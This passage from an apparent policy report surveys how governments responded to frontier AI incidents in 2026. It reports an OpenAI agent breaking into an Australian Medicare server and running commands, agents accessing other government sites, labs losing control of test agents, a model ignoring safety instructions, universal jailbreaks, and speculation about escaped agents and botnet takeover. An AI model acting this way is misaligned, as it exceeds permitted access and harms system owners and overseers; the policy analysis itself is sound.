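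In a June memorandum, Trump also told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Pentagon is thus a large customer of the companies the government is trying to supervise.

### A warning about encryption

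On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind two standards for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. These machines are still under development but could break much of today's encryption, including Diffie and Hellman's method from 1976. Unreleased versions of Claude had found a new theoretical way a quantum computer might attack post-quantum encryption too. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for existing security systems.

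Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. They did not name any systems. After examining the findings with the companies, the agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They asked government and industry to upgrade faster but did not set deadlines (The Paypers (2026)). In a separate advisory for operators of military and classified systems, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat".

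The two assessments are compatible because spies can store encrypted data until they are able to read it, which the NSA says adversaries are already doing. Suppose an agency keeps its old encryption until the end of 2030 and on the last day sends a file that must stay secret for ten years. The file is safe only if nobody learns to break that encryption before the end of 2040, and replacing it in 2031 doesn't protect copies already taken.

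The NSA's requests were specific. It told operators to:

- find every place where they use encryption that a quantum computer could break, and plan its replacement;
- move to the NSA's approved set of newer methods;
- make sure that equipment has enough memory and processing power for later upgrades;
- isolate and monitor anything they cannot fix immediately.

Hardware is the expensive part of the move to post-quantum encryption. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* explains that some devices check their own software with checks built into the hardware, so replacing the encryption can mean replacing the device.

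Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the guidance in their own joint statement. Another of the eight, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had described Anthropic's papers as purely theoretical the day before. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, then wrote that the company had received a briefing it could not yet fully describe and called the matter "a big deal", as quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

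Prince may have meant more than the four papers. Those papers deal with post-quantum methods, which the NSA wants everyone to adopt, so they would be a strange reason to adopt them faster. A private disclosure about older encryption would explain the advice better. This is a guess, because the government has not identified the discoveries, and the older methods need replacing regardless of what Anthropic found.

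The agencies could respond quickly because they were repeating existing advice with more urgency. In June Trump had ordered agencies to protect their most valuable systems with post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). The work may go more slowly, because NIST tests encryption products before agencies rely on them, and one of its officials told CyberScoop that recent staff losses had lengthened the queue.

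### Congress after the election

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The question combined AI and data centres, and much of the voters' anger was about electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence that voters want rules for frontier models.

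These majorities are large but too small to override a veto on their own. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need 31 House Republicans, or fewer if they win any of the three undecided seats, and 11 Republican senators. They would usually need four Republican senators even to send Trump an ordinary bill, because ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes.

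The first test may be the Frontier Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. She is now revising it and may go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Without his support, a stronger bill could pass the House easily but would be much less likely to survive a veto.

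A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus had more than two dozen members, drawn from both parties, by the end of November. It is an informal group and can't issue subpoenas. Its founders want it to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. Democrats have not decided which formal committee would do this work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, left open the possibility of a special AI committee, but the incoming heads of existing committees are lobbying against it because they would lose part of their jurisdiction.

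Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and hold hearings without Trump's signature. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, predicts that the new committees will question the Commerce Department about chip licences and CAISSI's independence, the Pentagon about AI in war planning, and CISA about how far the cuts have weakened it. Committees could also demand the testing framework that Protect Democracy failed to get.

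The states may act faster. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Attorneys general can sue companies under consumer law without waiting for new legislation.

### The Nvidia affair

According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The officials also said she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. In Lau and colleagues' account, Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, and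 Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vance pressed its directors. Lau and colleagues mention no allegation that Huang gave away secrets.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. On 19 November 2026 a Republican committee chairman released records showing that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China.

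On 16 November, 18 days after the first report, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which means American firms need a licence to supply them. Officials rarely write an export rule in 18 days, so they had probably been working on this one before the scandal.

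Members of both parties want to go further by adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, one of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries support including some restrictions. Once the controls were in that bill, Trump could block them only by vetoing all of it, including the money for the armed forces. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

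Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the discovery of Chinese spies inside American labs would be a major factor in making the government take AI seriously. The suspected spy was instead linked to a chip company, and the response so far concerns chips. The affair still moved Congress, which the Claude Code espionage campaign had not done a year earlier. It centred on a famous man and caused a collapse in Nvidia's share price, and several bills on the subject were already pending.

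### An intelligence chief or a civilian regulator?

Before Clayton's appointment, intelligence agencies wanted a larger part in evaluating frontier models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. They have a good case. The NSA has access to classified networks and knows which methods foreign hackers use. Foreign companies and governments are also trying to copy American models. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of doing so on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026)). A director of national intelligence can take such news directly to the president, which the acting head of a $10 million testing centre may not be able to do quickly.

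The case for a civilian regulator begins with the summer's breaches, in which American companies lost control of their own agents during tests and no foreign spy was involved. Judging whether a company has tested a product properly is ordinary regulatory work. The AP compares it with car safety, where government engineers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Institute for Law & AI wants compulsory reporting of incidents and the power to investigate serious ones (LawAI). An intelligence service is poorly suited to hold such powers over American companies, because it habitually keeps its findings secret and the law restricts what it may do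 at home.

Moving AI oversight from the intelligence agencies to a civilian body would not by itself protect it from politics, however. CAISI is civilian, yet the administration pushed out its director after four days, and the centre later stopped publishing its findings. The FTC is also civilian, and its chairman is now one of Clayton's deputies. Protecting oversight from politics would require a statute that, for example, gives the body's head a fixed term and requires published reasons for each decision.

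The arguments for intelligence agencies and for a civilian regulator mostly concern different tasks. Intelligence agencies are better at finding out what a model could do to a classified network and what a rival is stealing, while a civilian regulator is better at making decisions that bind a company and that others can check. It would make sense for the NSA to run the secret tests and for a civilian agency to decide how to act on the results. The civilian agency would need its own skilled testers, or it would end up relying on the NSA, as NIST did after the Computer Security Act.

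Clayton may agree. According to Hindustan Times, he has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI. Both are civilian regulators with permanent staff, published rules and powers granted by Congress. His task force has none of these, and creating a regulator with all three would take an act of Congress.

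## Other governments, 2023 to 2026

American companies trained the models behind most of the events of 2026, but other governments also had to decide how to respond. Britain had opened a testing institute before any serious incident. The European Union had passed an AI law, and China required companies to clear their chatbots with officials before offering them to the public. Australia had no binding rules for frontier AI when an OpenAI agent got into one of its government websites.

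### Britain builds a laboratory

In May 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who were warning publicly that AI might threaten human survival. His government had just promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. On 1 and 2 November, about eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

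Insiders had given a warning, ChatGPT had made it easier to believe, and Sunak wanted an issue on which Britain could lead. A research institute was also easy to approve because it needed no new law and placed no duties on companies. Birkland's account of focusing events explains little here because nobody had been hurt.

The institute's researchers measure what models can do in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and try to break the models' safeguards. Its first public survey found that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, but they found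 a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a criminal misuse team there, run jointly with the Home Office. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and many people therefore saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggested, because hacking and weapons had been central to it from the start.

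UK AISI is well funded for a body of its kind, with an annual budget of about £66 million according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article. But it depends on labs agreeing to share their models before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence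 of any outcome".

### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models but then delayed the bill, reportedly in part to stay close to the US government. It spent much of its effort on a dispute over AI and copyright. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and notes that the government had rejected a legal power to switch off an AI model in an emergency.

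Narayan warned in his October speech that a serious cyberattack on Britain like the one on Australia's health service was "likely, if not inevitable". He proposed using frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, where two pilot schemes had already helped to fix more than 1,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers also plan to amend a cybersecurity bill before Parliament so that it covers serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, as saying that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also said that a reporting duty might fall only on the hospitals and power companies that agents break into.

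Some MPs want to go much further. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or subvert the authorities. Officials could hardly test for that before such a system existed, so the bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build one. The bill had no government backing, and such bills rarely become law.

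### The European Union writes the rules first

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with no special rules for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT led the European Parliament to add some. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral, but most of the rules survived. The Act took effect in August 2024, companies' duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

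The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. GPT-4 would exceed the law's threshold and DeepSeek's V3 would not, though the Commission can also designate models below it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents.

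Enforcement can proceed in steps:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents and information.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or independent experts have warned of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it.
3. It can then require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.
4. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

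These powers are broader and much clearer than the export law that the US government used against Anthropic in June. Under them, a company knows in advance what it must do and can challenge a decision in court.

But the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission cannot test a model as the NSA tested Mythos, because it has no intelligence service or classified military networks. It can make a company reduce the risk that its model helps hackers, but France and Germany decide which AI their own armed forces use.

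The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, and exempts research and testing before that. Like Executive Order 14409, it might therefore not have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack, although lawyers could argue over how early in a model's development the Act's duties begin.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It failed and turned to a Medicare statistics site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

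Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, later released to parliament by the government, to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email nearly 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and began testing the claim after the weekend. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. By then officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

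| Stage | Interval |
|---|---|
| Breach, 19 June, to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email to Services Australia, 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| Prime minister's office to public announcement, 24 September | 5 days |
| Announcement to the review's recommendations, 10 November | 47 days |

OpenAI's delays account for 83 of the 97 days before the public knew. The company has signed a European code of practice that allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A similar Australian rule might have removed most of the delay between OpenAI noticing the problem and reporting it, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice or the time the report sat unread in a Canberra inbox.

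At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and now thought it better to share partial information early. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own. OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents.

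### From a breach to a bill

The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair then wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asking for independent auditors inside the labs and early access to new models for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that they would make this access a condition for any company training frontier models in Australia. Data centres give the government some bargaining power over labs based abroad.

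On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from its own review, including one to consider making time-limited reports of dangerous AI behaviour compulsory. It also announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these requirements, with the AI Safety Institute as its technical adviser. The law firm Piper Alderman's note *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government had not yet set the penalties or decided which models the law would cover.

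The review suggested protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, but also considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. These recommendations are in tension, because a company that expects prosecutors to read its report has a reason to keep it vague. The November announcement did not settle how officials could use what companies tell them.

A Senate committee had already asked for an AI law in late 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. In December 2025 the government set aside its plans for compulsory AI safeguards and chose to rely on existing laws. The breach revived a shelved proposal, much as Kingdon would expect.

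Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the Senate on 24 November that emerging technology was one of six shifts changing the world and that AI made foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise", according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*. Her advance text, reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge*, said the race to build advanced models should not "reward speed over prudence". She compared Australia's possible role with its past work on nuclear non-proliferation. The same month, Albanese and China's premier, Li Qiang, agreed to set up a bilateral AI dialogue, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*.

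### How China describes the danger

In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

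China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, has mostly warned the public about AI in terms of leaked data, foreign spying and tampered training data. A safety framework issued in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, also covers misuse for weapons and loss of human control.

China's binding rules mostly govern what AI services show the public. Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, so they too could fail to cover a dangerous model inside a lab.

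Western observers disagree about how seriously to take China's talk of AI safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that concern about catastrophic risks had spread from Chinese scientists to the political elite. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, stresses that the armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an enemy. He said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

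China also has a commercial and diplomatic interest in the subject, and promotes freely available models abroad while the United States restricts chips. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

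A government can fear losing control of AI and still want to lead in it, as the American government does. Its speeches can't show which aim it would put first if they conflicted. There would be much better evidence of Beijing's priorities if it held back one of its own leading models over a danger unrelated to politics and let an American rival get ahead.

### A hotline with two names

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, as the two governments prepared for Xi's September visit to the United States. On 25 September, at the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

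| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence", a term both leaders had agreed to use | "AI"; Beijing respects the American wording |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Military AI, discussed on 19 November | No major military operation without a human involved | AI must stay under human control, with no military limits named |

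The first two rows come from the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and from accounts in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference over the name matters little, but the one over weapons is more serious because Bessent described the understanding on television, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and VOA found no written statement of it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, asks whether a commander could satisfy the American version by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. In November 2024, Xi and Biden had agreed more narrowly that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

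On 20 November Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his refusals in September. He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The best argument for a US-China incident channel is that a runaway agent looks like an attack. If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese engineers would see an intruder working from American servers, and Washington would need to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. Washington could do that only if it knew what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules making companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. If a lab took as long to tell Washington as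 OpenAI took to tell Canberra, the warning would arrive almost three months late.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether that session took place. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, within the deadline, but a conversation between leaders can't settle practical details such as who answers the phone or what counts as an incident.

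### Four governments, five signs

| Sign of attention | Britain | European Union | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head of government acts | Yes, in 2023 | Partly: the Commission proposed the law | Yes, from September 2026 | Yes |
| A named body is responsible | UK AISI for testing | The Commission's AI Office | AI Safety Institute; regulator planned | Several, with the Cyberspace Administration leading on public services |
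| Money or staff | About £66 million a year | A dedicated office | A new institute | Hard to see from outside |
| Officials can test unreleased models | Yes, if the lab agrees | Limited, since its powers mainly concern models on the market | Not yet | Yes, before a public launch |
| The state can compel | Not over frontier models | Yes, since August 2026 | Planned for 2027 | Yes |

China does well in the table partly because any official test of an unreleased model counts, whatever its purpose. An official who checks a chatbot's answers about the Communist Party before release may learn nothing about whether it can hack a bank.

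### Harm, law or labs?

Direct harm best explains Australia's timing. In December 2025 the government had the same evidence about AI as everyone else and chose to rely on existing laws. Eleven months later, after an AI agent had gained access to a government website, it promised to create a regulator. But harm can't explain why Britain and the EU acted in 2023 and 2024, and the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, did not lead to an American law.

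Legal tradition explains the form these responses took. The EU sets conditions for selling products across its market, and it did much the same for AI models. China has long licensed and censored information services. Australia had already made foreign technology companies bargain with news publishers and keep children under 16 off social media, so a regulator for foreign AI labs was a familiar remedy. Britain does not fit this pattern well, because it also regulates foreign internet companies but has no equivalent law for frontier AI.

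The location of the labs helps to explain that exception. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain but belongs to an American company, and UK AISI's most valuable asset is early access that American companies and officials can withdraw. A law making that access compulsory might secure it, or might annoy American officials enough that they end it. Ministers have so far chosen not to take that risk. The EU also depends on American models, but it has about 450 million people, and few labs would want to leave a market of that size. Australia has about 28 million, so its new law will be a harder test of whether a country without frontier labs can make the labs comply.

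China has several labs and regulates their public products closely, so having labs does not by itself make a government reluctant to regulate. But officials in both Washington and Beijing see the labs as a source of national power. France behaved similarly on a smaller scale when it tried to soften the AI Act to benefit Mistral. Of the three explanations, legal tradition accounts for the most cases, but it does little to predict when a government will act. Four governments are also too few to separate the effect of legal tradition from that of their other differences.

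## Events that could prompt stronger action

Australia promised a law after an AI agent got into one government website, while the United States responded to breaches over the summer with an unenforceable accord. Six kinds of event might push the US government to take stronger action. The table shows who would probably notice each one first, who would hear about it next, and what officials could do without a new law.

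| Event | First to notice | Next to hear | Existing powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals model weights | The lab, or an intelligence agency that sees the copy in use | The FBI, if the lab calls it | Prosecution, sanctions, export controls |
| A Chinese model equals or passes American ones | Anyone who tests it, or only spies if China keeps it secret | Everyone, or only the president | Chip controls, bans on government devices |
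| AI causes infrastructure to fail | The operator | Its regulator and CISA | Emergency orders to the operator |
| Biological attack or near miss | Hospitals, or the lab or DNA supplier that blocks the attempt | Health officials and the FBI | Quarantine, stockpiled medicines, prosecution |
| AI largely automates AI research | The lab | Evaluators and investors, if the lab tells them | Requests, and perhaps the Defense Production Act |
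| Sudden loss of jobs | Employers | The public, through official statistics | Lower interest rates and existing benefits |

Most of these powers deal with a foreign rival, a criminal or the damage after an event. Congress wrote none of them to control how a lab trains or tests a model.

### A stolen model

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and American codebreakers identified him only in 1949. An intelligence agency might discover a stolen model in a similar way and keep quiet to protect its source.

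There is evidence that insiders have taken secrets, but none that they have taken weights. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a court convicted a former Google engineer in January of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In early October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights, but he offers no evidence. The assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than the third of Rand's five security levels make a theft plausible but do not show that one has happened.

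A theft of model weights would be hard to prove, because a Chinese lab whose models suddenly improved might have stolen the weights, trained on an American model's answers or done good research of its own. The natural response to a theft would be to protect the labs rather than restrain them. Wiblin suggests doing both through a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

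### A Chinese model in front

UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If that lag held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was due between August and November. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. According to Mint, the security firm Irregular found that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai carried out complex simulated cyberattacks in some tests and repeatedly ignored safety instructions in others.

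The gap in ability between American and Chinese labs can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If American labs start improving twice as fast and Chinese labs stay six months behind, the gap becomes as large as a year's progress at the old rate.

China might also take the lead gradually, by gaining market share, without releasing any single model that shocks people. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a report by House Republicans on American companies' use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, 60 per cent of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool told the committees that they chose models for reasons such as performance, cost and flexibility.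 Uren finds the report vague about particular security risks and worries more that American labs will lose on price.

Officials could not recall a model once its weights were public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls still work after release, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. People drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's R1, and they would probably do so again. A Chinese lead in AI would certainly get Washington's attention, but it would strengthen the case for helping American labs more than the case for supervising them.

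### Six days in November

On Thursday 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and Teams services failed worldwide and took more than 24 hours to recover fully. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights. JPMorgan Chase had banking problems on Monday. On Tuesday, Apple, Marriott and an NSA network for classified communications had outages.

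Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Monday that an unnamed technology expert blamed "SI", the administration's term for AI. According to Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026), the expert theorised that AI had been rewriting code in old programs and that each repair disrupted something else. Mullin added that he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack.

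Investigators had already found more ordinary causes for the two largest failures, as IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* explains. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect present in its gateway servers since July. A routine transfer of Teams traffic exposed the defect when about 14 per cent of server capacity was already out of use. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the rest, until more than 80 per cent had stopped responding. At the FAA, old equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds while a contractor was installing a new router in Arkansas. The agency's head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". JPMorgan blamed its own failure on a software bug.

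Townhall found the expert's theory convincing partly because the FAA had expanded an AI program for managing airspace three days before the failure. The timing is suggestive, but the FAA's initial findings do not involve that program.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner said that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that organisations have to install many patches at once. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected such patches had caused the outages. She could be right about the NSA or some companies, but her explanation does not fit the two best-documented failures, because Microsoft's defect was four months old and the FAA's trouble began with a router.

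Others thought the outages were too numerous to be a coincidence. One company founder told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), that this was "statistically improbable". That depends on how many organisations could have made the news. Suppose 300 large organisations each have a newsworthy outage once every two years, independently of one another. There would be about three outages a week on average, and six or more in about one week in 14. The numbers are invented, and a nationwide halt to flights is much rarer than a bank's software bug, so the calculation shows only that a cluster of outages is weak evidence of a common cause.

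The right response depends on the cause. A foreign attack might justify sanctions or retaliation. If an AI agent had escaped, investigators would examine a lab's logs and training methods. Badly tested repairs would call for better software practice, and a faulty router for newer equipment. In 1998 officials suspected Iraq of intrusions that turned out to be the work of teenagers, and a similar mistake about China could be far more dangerous. Politicians may also name a cause before investigators find it, as Mullin did while the FAA was still looking for the root cause.

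False alarms also do harm. One traveller told FOX 5 Atlanta that she had stocked up on supplies because she did not trust the news (*FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*). If an AI agent shuts down a bank next year, some people will remember that officials wrongly blamed AI in November, and others will disbelieve any official denial.

Opinions differ widely on how likely a real case is. In September Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that security experts doubt this, because the internet is fragmented and such a botnet would need vast resources. An attack on a few widely used suppliers would be easier and could still disrupt banks and airlines, just as Microsoft's accident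 disrupted offices around the world.

### A biological attack, or nearly one

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology took place in mid-2025, and AI labs have since replaced the models it tested several times. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

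The labs' own thresholds suggest more reason for concern. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework set a "High" level for models that give novices meaningful help with known threats and a "Critical" one for models that let experts create highly dangerous new threats.

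A near miss might never become public, because a lab could block a user's questions about a pathogen with its classifiers and close the account without telling anyone outside. After an attack, investigators would need the attacker's conversations with the model to show that AI had helped. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on a private computer, no company would have a record of them.

The response to the anthrax letters suggests that a biological attack would quickly bring money and criminal penalties. But the government could spend that money on vaccines and faster DNA screening without changing anything at the AI labs, especially if the evidence of AI's role in the attack was disputed.

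### When AI does the research

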